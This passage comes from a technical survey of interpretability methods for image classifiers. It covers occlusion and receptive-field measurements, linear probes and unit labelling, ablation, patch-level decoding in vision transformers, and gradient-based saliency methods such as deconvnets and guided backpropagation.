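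Better evidence came from *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014), in which Long, Zhang and Darrell used activations to match parts directly. They aligned photographs of different objects from the same category, such as two cats, by matching their layer 4 activations, then transferred labelled keypoints, such as an eye, from one photograph to another. A keypoint counted as correct if it landed within 10% of the longer side of the object's bounding box. Aligning by activations placed 24.9% of keypoints correctly, compared with 24.7% for SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor, and 19.9% for copying keypoints from similar photographs without any alignment. The activations therefore contained usable information about corresponding parts, although about three-quarters of the keypoints still landed in the wrong place.

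### Discrepancy maps for single units

Each of Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5 maps describes one feature map in one photograph. Zhou and colleagues wanted the typical region that excites a unit, so they combined occlusion maps from many photographs. They started with 200,000 images, roughly half scenes and half objects, and selected those that activated the unit most strongly.

They made copies of each selected image and covered a different place in each copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. Moving the patch three pixels at a time gave about 5,000 copies per image. They ran the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation differed from its value for the original. These differences form a discrepancy map, in which large values mark the places where the patch changed the activation most. One patch covers about 0.2% of the image, so the map can show much finer structure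 than one made with a square that hides a whole face.

A lamp may be on the left in one bedroom and on the right in another, and averaging the raw maps would smear the lamp across both places. Zhou and colleagues therefore shifted each discrepancy map so that its centre lay at the position of the maximum activation, and only then averaged them. If $D_n$ is the map for image $n$ and $c_n$ the position of the maximum activation in that image, the average over $K$ images is

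$$R(u)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}D_n(c_n+u)$$

where $u$ is the distance and direction from the centre. $R$ is the unit's empirical receptive field. Zhou and colleagues used it to cut out the part of each image that excited the unit, and paid workers then gave the units names.

Because the method averages across images, a unit that responds to lamps in some images and to round tables in others gets a single receptive field that may describe neither response well. The method also uses only images that excite the unit strongly, and a different region could matter when the response is weak.

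### Receptive fields in theory and in measurement

To calculate a theoretical receptive field, let $k_l$ be the width of the filter or pooling window in step $l$ and $s_l$ its stride. The width $r_l$ of the receptive field and the distance $j_l$ in pixels between neighbouring units are

$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,j_{l-1},\qquad j_l=s_l\,j_{l-1}$$

starting from $r_0=j_0=1$ for a single pixel. The first layer of the 2012 network has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so $r=11$ and $j=4$. Pooling over three units with a stride of 2 widens the field to $11+2\times4=19$ and doubles the distance to 8. The next filters are five units wide, which gives $19+4\times8=51$. After the last pooling step the field is 195 pixels wide. The same calculation for Zeiler and Fergus's modified network gives 139 pixels for layer 5 before pooling, on an image 224 pixels wide.

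Zhou and colleagues measured two networks with the 2012 architecture. One had learned 205 categories of scene from the Places collection, and the other had learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories. All widths are in pixels:

| Layer | In theory | Measured, Places | Measured, ImageNet | Places measurement as share of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| Pool 2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
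| Conv 3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| Conv 4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| Pool 5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

The region that measurably affects a pool 5 unit in the Places network is 72 pixels wide and covers about 14% of the theoretical field's area. The figure for pool 1 is less informative, because a patch 11 pixels wide can't precisely locate the edges of a 19-pixel field.

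Long and colleagues found similar localisation without covering anything. They divided a photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replaced each one with the patches from other photographs that had the most similar activations. The tyres of a bicycle and the facial features of a cat reappeared in the right places, although the receptive fields behind those activations were many times wider than a patch and the replacements could have shown something from anywhere within them.

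The measured widths for the Places and ImageNet networks differ by less than two pixels in every layer, although the networks learned different tasks from different photographs. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from the architecture.

### Why central pixels have more influence

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the narrowing mathematically. They measured a pixel's influence by the gradient

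$$\frac{\partial y_{0,0}}{\partial x_{i,j}}$$

which is the rate at which the central output unit $y_{0,0}$ changes when pixel $x_{i,j}$ changes very slightly. To compute it, they set the gradient to 1 at the central output unit and to 0 at all the others, and then propagated it backwards through the network to the pixels.

Their simplest case shows the reason for the narrowing. Take a single row of pixels and a stack of layers with filters three pixels wide, all weights equal to one and no rectification. The gradient at each pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the output unit:

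| Layers | Paths from each pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |

With three layers, the central pixel can reach the output by seven paths and each outermost pixel by only one. As the number of layers grows, the central limit theorem turns this pattern into a Gaussian, or bell curve. For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

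$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The influential region therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to it. With three-pixel filters and a stride of 1, counting everything within two standard deviations of the centre gives these widths:

| Layers | Theoretical width | Width within two standard deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
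| 5 | 11 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 29.2 | 18% |

The derivation covers networks without rectification, and Luo and colleagues extend it to ReLU networks by assuming that the gradients don't depend on the weights. In experiments with artificial networks, the influential region grew in proportion to the number of layers raised to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Its share of the theoretical field shrank with an exponent of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

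Training widens the influential region. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide to label every part of a street scene. Its influential region was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. A second network, trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, had a theoretical field 74 pixels wide, but its influential region didn't fill the image even after training. Path counting explains why the centre dominates, but it can't by itself predict the size of a trained network's influential region.

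The discrepancy map also differs from the gradient because Zhou and colleagues replaced 121 pixels at once with random content, while a gradient measures the effect of a very small change to a single pixel. If rectification has set a unit to zero, its gradient is zero for every pixel, which is partly why Luo and colleagues had to average over many runs. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing images that strongly activated the unit.

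Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, compared the two accounts on VGG16, a deeper convolutional network with small filters. They measured receptive fields with an occluder and then fitted a straight line between the measured widths and the square root of the theoretical ones:

| VGG16 layer | In theory | Measured by occlusion | Fitted square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|
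| conv2_2 | 14 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 25.4 | 31.4 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 104.2 | 95.4 |

The curve comes from the same measurements, so the rough agreement is a weak test of the theory. The deviations also follow a pattern, with the measured fields narrower than the curve in the middle layers and wider in the last one. Xiang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to pooling, which widens receptive fields, an effect the simple stack of layers doesn't include, and to noise in the measurements.

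VGG16's last convolutional layer and pool 5 in the 2012 architecture have theoretical receptive fields of nearly the same width, 196 and 195 pixels, but the measured widths are 104 and about 72. Some of this gap may come from the definition of width. A discrepancy map fades gradually towards its edges, so the measured width depends on the cutoff chosen. Xiang and colleagues count the pixels whose value is at least the average within the theoretical field, then take the square root of that count. A stricter threshold would give a smaller receptive field for the same network.

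Xiang and colleagues used the measurements in their work on an object detector called SSD. It finds the smallest objects from layer conv4_3, where a unit responds mainly to a region about 54 pixels wide. A region that size includes little of the surroundings, which can help identify a tiny sheep in a field. They added layers that bring in a wider area and improved the detection of small objects.

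### Gaussian occluders

A hard-edged occluder adds edges to the image that can excite units by themselves. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a soft occluder to reduce this problem. They trained one network on images and another on recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice, so that an image and the neural response to it produced similar feature maps. They then used occlusion to find which parts of an image shaped the image network's feature map.

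Their occluder blends the image into the average brightness of the surrounding area:

$$I_{\mathrm{occ}}=(1-G)\,I+G\,\bar{I},\qquad G=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the image, $\bar{I}$ the local average, $d$ the distance from the occluder's centre and $\sigma$ is 4 pixels. The image disappears completely at the centre and becomes gradually more visible further out. The occluder moved in steps of two pixels across images of 68 by 270 pixels, and at each position Wang and colleagues measured how different the whole feature map had become. They call the result a receptive field map, though it describes the response of a whole layer to one image, whereas Zhou and colleagues' receptive fields belong to single units.

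Wang and colleagues rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and marked the regions above 0.6. They found about six regions per image, with an average area of 148 pixels, and concluded that the features are localised and spread over several parts of the image. The number of regions is informative, but their size depends heavily on the occluder. Even if only one pixel mattered, this procedure would mark a region of roughly 100 pixels, assuming the feature map changed in proportion to how much of that pixel the occluder hid. Repeating the measurement with a narrower Gaussian occluder would show how much of the 148 pixels belongs to the features.

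### Tokens that carry evidence from elsewhere

In a convolutional network, the position of an activation limits which pixels can affect it. Pixels outside the unit's theoretical receptive field have no effect, and those near the field's centre usually matter most. It is therefore reasonable, though imprecise, to enlarge a layer 5 feature map to the size of the photograph and treat its bright areas as locations.

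Vision transformers have no such limit. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) explains that only self-attention moves information between patches. The first self-attention step already connects all of them. *SAP-ViT* (2026) concludes from this that an influential token's position at the end of the network does not necessarily identify the input region responsible for its contribution.

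*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how much this matters in classifiers that explain a decision by assigning evidence to parts of an object, such as a bird's head or wing. These classifiers read the evidence for the head from the tokens at the head's position. Tomczyk and colleagues credit *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) with the earlier finding that features of one part absorb information from the object's other parts.

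In their first test, they passed each part through the transformer alone, with all other patch tokens removed. They ran it with the original weights and again after retraining the last layers under the same restriction. In their second test, which is a form of occlusion, they replaced the pixels of one part with the mean colour and recorded how much evidence the classifier still assigned to that part. If $e_n(x)$ is the evidence for part $n$ in image $x$, and $x_{-n}$ is the image without that part, the retained share is

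$$\frac{\sum_n|e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n|e_n(x)|}$$

The table shows five of the classifiers on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. All figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Parts isolated | Isolated and retrained | Evidence retained without the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 82.5 |
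| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 11.6 |

For the first three classifiers, more than 80% of the evidence assigned to a part remained after its pixels were removed. SOP, which already encodes its groups of features separately, retained far less.

The falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. A transformer that has always received whole images may fail on an isolated part because the input is unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer lost 33 percentage points when Tomczyk and colleagues isolated its parts but regained 29 after retraining, so most of the fall doesn't prove that it needed evidence from elsewhere in the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer remained far below their normal accuracy, which is stronger evidence that they did.

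Retained evidence can also be misleading, because a score may include a large constant unrelated to the image. This may be the case for ProtoViT. Its evidence for a part changed by only 9.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues removed all the other parts, but 82.5% of it remained when they removed the part itself. A score that changes little in both cases may reflect redundant evidence, or it may be mostly a constant.

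Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier, IsoPartFormer, provides a cleaner comparison. It processes each part separately and retained 5.9% of the evidence after they replaced the part with the mean colour. A version with full attention retained 86.0%. This suggests that attention between patches is the cause in that model, though the explanation for ProtoViT may differ. Separating the parts lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the three collections where they compared the two versions.

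An experimenter can still locate the evidence a standard vision transformer uses by covering patches of the input and recording how a token changes, as Zhou and colleagues did with convolutional units. The occluder's position gives the location, so the token's position in the grid doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues' re-centring step is less useful here, though, because it assumes that the relevant pixels lie around the position of the strongest activation.

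## Testing what each layer's activations contain

An occlusion map locates the pixels that drive a layer's activations, but it doesn't show what can be inferred about the photograph from those activations alone. To measure that, researchers train simple classifiers called linear probes on the frozen network's activations. They test each probe on images held out from its training and compare accuracy across layers.

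### From layer 1 to layer 7

Zeiler and Fergus ran this test before anyone called it probing. They kept the first few layers of their ImageNet network and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, on the activations. The photographs came from two other collections, Caltech-101 with 30 training images per category and Caltech-256 with 60. Accuracies are percentages:

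| Layers kept | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 ± 0.7 | 24.6 ± 0.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 66.2 ± 0.5 | 39.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 46.0 ± 0.3 |
| 1 to 4 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.1 |
| 1 to 5 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 65.6 ± 0.3 |
| 1 to 7 | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 71.7 ± 0.2 |

Zeiler and Fergus describe a steady improvement as layers are added, with the best results from using all of them, and their Caltech-256 results fit this description. On Caltech-101, whether layers 6 and 7 help depends on the classifier on top. A softmax classifier gained 2.5 points between layer 5 and layer 7, but an SVM did no better.

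The low figure for layer 1 could reflect overfitting rather than missing information. Layer 1 outputs 290,400 activations per image and layer 5 only 9,216, while Caltech-101 provides about 3,000 training images. If the SVM received every activation, it could overfit far more easily at layer 1.

### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For layer $k$ with activations $h_k$, their probe computes

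$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k+b)$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. This training problem is convex, so it has no inferior local minima in which the probe could get stuck.

A later layer can't contain more information about the label than an earlier one, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. This is the data processing inequality. Probe accuracy still tends to rise with depth, because a linear classifier can use only information that a weighted sum can separate, and later layers tend to hold more of the label information in that form.

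Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and its label is "edge" when they differ. A probe that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the pixels can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If a layer then computes $\max(0,a-b)$ and $\max(0,b-a)$, the sum of these two units is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, so the same kind of probe on this layer can classify all four correctly. Yet the layer holds less information than the pixels, because it no longer distinguishes two dark pixels from two bright ones.

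Alain and Bengio tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. To keep the probes small, they pooled each feature map (or channel) into a single number:

| Numbers given to the probe | Probe error, from first to last layer of that width |
|---|---|
| 3 (input image) | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

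The first row is weak evidence of what the pixels contain, because the probe received only one number per colour. Later probes also received more numbers than earlier ones, which might explain part of the improvement. But depth clearly matters independently of width, because the error also fell among layers of equal width and didn't fall at the step from 512 numbers to 1,024.

A probe can reach high accuracy even on a layer that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before training it. Its random filters alone reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful comparison for any probe.

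### Naming single units

A probe combines all the activations it receives, so its accuracy doesn't show what any one unit responds to. To find that out, Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 image segments that activated each unit most, cut out using the receptive fields from their discrepancy maps. Workers named the common theme, marked the segments that didn't fit and put the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers included three decoys per unit to catch careless workers.

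A unit's precision is the share of the 60 segments that fit its theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, the threshold Zhou and colleagues set for including a unit in their statistics. In the last pooling layer of the network trained on scenes, they found 15 units that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that each detected a different type of lamp. The layer had 256 units, of which 115 did not detect objects.

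This network was trained without object labels, so Zhou and colleagues investigated why it had learned some objects and not others. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a set of annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. The second correlation suggests that the units help classify scenes, although a correlation across object types doesn't show that any particular unit does.

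Paying workers for every new network is slow, and two workers may describe the same segments differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a collection of images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labelled as concept $c$, the score is

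$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This "intersection over union" is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

That is a lenient standard. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and people labelled 1,000 pixels as "lamp", an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. But the strict activation threshold makes high scores difficult. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

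They also checked the labels with human raters, using units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description:

| Layer | Units in the check | Human label rated descriptive | Network Dissection label rated descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

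The automatic labels are least reliable in the early layers, partly because the program can only choose labels from the collection, which has few words for simple patterns. For one conv4 unit, a person wrote "windows" and the program chose "chequered".

Bau and colleagues then tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They rotated the 256 activations in conv5 of a scene network with a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns each activation into a mixture of all 256. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation wouldn't change what a linear probe can read, because weights of $WQ^{\mathsf T}$ applied to $Qh$ give the same result as $W$ applied to $h$. So two layers can hold the same linearly readable information while only one has units that people can name.

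A layer can represent a concept even if no single unit does. Fong's *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes Net2Vec, a method that looks for concepts in combinations of units.

### The dispute over object detectors

The names come from images or regions that excite a unit strongly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, also examined what happens with all the other images. They ran 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, the 2012 competition network, and applied several measures to the same units:

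- Precision is the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belong to one category.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity compares a unit's mean activation for the category, $\mu_A$, with its mean for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$. It equals $(\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A})$.
- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a category's images that activate the unit more than any image from another category does.
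- Maximum informedness takes the threshold that best separates the category from the rest. It equals the share of the category's images above the threshold minus the share of all other images above it.

One unit in layer 6 had a precision of 0.98, since 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. Its mean selectivity was 0.92, so the average monarch activated it 24 times as strongly as the average other image. It is a monarch detector by Zhou and colleagues' standard, but those 59 images are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the photographs, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. No unit had a recall above 0.08 at perfect precision. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

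The evidence against treating high precision as a sign of a detector is convincing, because sixty images provide almost no information about how a unit responds to the other 1,182 monarchs. The wider conclusion is less secure because some of the measures are very strict. A single unusual photograph from another category can sharply reduce recall at perfect precision.

The most quoted figure also needs careful reading. For the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the images without monarchs crossed the threshold. That is up to 65,000 photographs, compared with at most 1,241 of monarchs, so up to about 98% of the images above the threshold could be false alarms, which doesn't quite agree with the reported 99%. The share is this high mostly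 because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. The unit would be useless for finding monarchs by itself, but later layers can combine it with many others.

Gale and colleagues also counted ImageNet categories, whereas Zhou and colleagues' workers could choose any name. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a unit that responded to every dog and to nothing else would have low precision for any one breed, although most people would call it a dog detector.

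To test units from Network Dissection, Gale and colleagues chose "bus", which corresponds to three ImageNet categories. They plotted the highest-scoring bus unit from each of three networks. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the units reached a precision of 0.75.

Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit's threshold should produce more hits than either misses or false alarms. The monarch unit fails this standard, so it is safer to describe it as responding to something common in monarch photographs.

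### Readable information that the network may not use

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this on language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe has to decide whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the control task in two steps: give every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabel all the text accordingly. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

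$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 94% on random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 3 points, and memorising could account for most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

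*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a control can be too different from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. Later controls match the suspected shortcut more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states at successive positions in its reasoning, where a probe could do well by recognising the position. One of its controls therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Image probes could use a similar control, because objects in photographs are often near the centre.

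*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Later layers may still not use it. To measure whether they do, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommends an intervention, which means changing the activations and then checking the network's output.

The simplest intervention on a single unit is ablation, which removes the unit and leaves the image unchanged. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit barely affected a network's overall accuracy but significantly reduced its accuracy on some classes.

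*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports how removing groups of units affected a scene classifier. The layer has 512 units, and the experiment ranked them by their importance for recognising ski resorts:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance is 50%) | All scene classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
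| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were close to both necessary and sufficient for this class, and averages over all the classes were similar. This is direct evidence that the network uses these units, which neither a probe nor a unit's name provides. It also answers part of Gale and colleagues' criticism, since a unit can matter to a class without being a good detector of it. Gale and colleagues cite similar ablation results but argue that such units still shouldn't be called "object detectors".

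### Decoding the patches of a vision transformer

Experimenters can test a vision transformer's activations without training a probe. The network's final classifier, or head, normally takes only the class token as input, but an experimenter can apply it to each patch token instead and draw the "elephant" scores as a map. Many researchers expect the patches on the elephant to score highest.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on photographs with outlined objects. For each image, they compared the average score of the object's patches with that of the background patches, then computed the share of images in which the object scored higher. They call a model "aligned" if this share is at least two-thirds and "inverted" if it is below one-third.

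Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two fell in between. A standard model, ViT-B/16, put the object higher in 98.4% of images, while the same architecture trained with a different optimisation method did so in 6.4%. The inverted classifiers still labelled photographs accurately. Schaffer and colleagues also tested 26 models trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP. They scored each patch by its similarity to a caption naming the object, and found that all 26 models were inverted.

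They prove for a very small transformer that accuracy doesn't determine the direction. In a simplified version of the argument, an object patch carries evidence of 4 and the background patches carry 0. Attention multiplies the evidence by $\alpha$ as it copies it to the class token, and the head divides by $\alpha$, so the class score is 4 whatever the value of $\alpha$. Applying the head directly to the patches, however, gives the object a score of $4/\alpha$, which is 2 when $\alpha=2$ and −2 when $\alpha=-2$. The background stays at 0, so the map for $\alpha=-2$ is inverted. With a very large $\alpha$, the map is almost blank. Training optimizes only the class score, so it doesn't favor any of these networks over the others.

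The proof covers one attention layer and doesn't predict what a real model will do. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images, each with an object patch hidden in noise. The direction of the maps depended on how strongly the object varied compared with the noise. Sometimes it also differed between runs that used the same kind of data but different random seeds.

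An inverted map is still informative. If the object scores lower than the background in more than 90% of images, the patches clearly distinguish the two, but the head gives the difference the opposite sign. A probe trained on labelled patches could learn the right sign. Anyone who uses the head as it is should first check the sign on photographs where the object's position is known.

### Using probes to locate regions

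Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 probes can't locate anything because pooling discards the positions, but methods that keep the positions can. Zhou and colleagues used their workers' labels to draw boxes around objects wherever a named unit was strongly active. This named each region and took one run of the network, whereas an occlusion map takes hundreds. The boxes show where named units respond, but not which of those objects affected the scene label. In a vision transformer, even the position of a response may be misleading, because tokens absorb information from other patches.

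An experimenter can find which parts of a photograph a probe's output depends on by covering each part in turn and recording that output instead of the class score. Suppose a probe detects tennis balls from the layer 3 activations of Zeiler and Fergus's network. If its output falls when the square hides the ball, the probe depends on the ball; if it falls when the square hides the grass, the probe relies on the association between tennis balls and lawns. Either result depends on the probe's weights as well as the network's, so testing whether the network's own answer depends on the ball requires a second map, made from the class score. The experimenter can make both maps from the same covered photographs.

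## Tracing scores back to pixels: deconvnets, saliency maps and class activation maps

An occlusion map takes hundreds of runs of the network because each run tests only one position. Other methods start from the activation or class score to be explained and work backwards through the layers towards the pixels, so a single backward pass can produce a complete map. Most of them use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training by applying the chain rule layer by layer from output to input. These methods need access to the network's weights, whereas occlusion needs only its output.

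### The deconvnet step by step

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to draw the pattern behind a single activation. The deconvnet learns nothing itself and reuses the filters of the trained classifier:

1. Run the photograph through the classifier. In every max pooling step, record which position held the largest activation. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
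3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and put zeros everywhere else in that neighbourhood.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which turn the layer's values into values for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

For step 3, suppose the classifier pooled the activations (1, 5, 2, 0). It passed on the 5, and the switch recorded the second position. If the value 3 reaches this pooling layer on the way back, unpooling puts it in the second position and fills the rest with zeros, giving (0, 3, 0, 0).

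For step 5, suppose a filter has the weights (1, −2, 1). In the forward direction, it multiplies three inputs by these weights and adds up the products. The transposed filter multiplies a single value by each weight and places the results at the three input positions, so a value of 3 becomes (3, −6, 3). Where results from different values overlap, they add up.

The resulting picture is as detailed as the photograph, unlike a map made with a 45-pixel grey square. Zeiler and Fergus used such pictures to improve the 2012 network. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and its second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The top-5 error on the validation images was 18.1% for their copy of the 2012 network and 16.5%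 for their modified version. The modified version also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the visualisations may not account for all of the improvement.

Each picture shows only one activation, which Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge as a general shortcoming. A class score depends on thousands of activations together.

The pictures also resemble the photograph partly because the switches carry information about it down to the pixels. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) applied the deconvnet to a network that had no max pooling and therefore no switches. The resulting pictures showed no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. So when a deconvnet picture shows a lifelike dog's face, the unit may not detect every detail of that face. The occlusion check on the layer 5 maps confirmed where the relevant pattern was, but a grey square is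 too coarse to check the details.

### Saliency maps from a linear approximation

Simonyan and colleagues started from the class score instead. Their reasoning begins with a classifier simple enough to read directly, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$S_c(x)=w_c^{\mathsf T}x+b_c$$

Here a pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large influence on the score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given photograph $x_0$ a linear function approximates it. The first-order Taylor expansion gives

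$$S_c(x)\approx S_c(x_0)+g^{\mathsf T}(x-x_0),\qquad g=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The gradient $g$ plays the part of the weights, and one backward pass computes it for all the pixels. Since every pixel has three colour values, it also has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among them:

$$M_{ij}=\max_r|g_{ijr}|$$

where $r$ runs over red, green and blue. If a pixel's gradients are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.7. The bright pixels in the map are those where the smallest change would alter the score the most. To match the way their classifier made its predictions, they computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them.

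Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program names the object and draws a box around it. They expected a map to pick out only the most telling part of an object, so they added a colour segmentation step. They modelled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. A program called GraphCut then used these models to label every pixel as object or background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

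With five guesses per image, the method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with boxes. Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained only on labels, but it beat their own 2012 entry, a supervised system with an error of 50.0%.

Wrong labels, rather than the maps, caused some of the 46.4% error, since a box counts only if its label is also right. The network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images. If it was similar on the test images, the method drew an acceptable box for about 65% of the photographs it labelled correctly. Some of that success is due to GraphCut, which can extend a few bright pixels on a dog's nose to the rest of the dog if it is the same colour.

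### Three rules at the ReLU

The deconvnet and the gradient look like different inventions, but Simonyan and colleagues showed that they treat most layers identically. The gradient also passes through a convolution by way of the flipped filter, and through max pooling by way of the position that held the maximum. The main difference is at the rectification step, or ReLU. (The deconvnet also leaves out the contrast normalisation in Zeiler and Fergus's network.)

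Let $h$ be the input to a ReLU on the forward pass, and $s$ the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. The gradient passes $s$ on only where $h$ was positive, because a unit that output zero would still output zero after a tiny change to its input. The deconvnet passes $s$ on only where $s$ itself is positive, whatever the value of $h$.

Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in a method they called guided backpropagation, which passes the signal on only where both numbers are positive. For three units, the results are:

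| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input $h$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal $s$ | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 |
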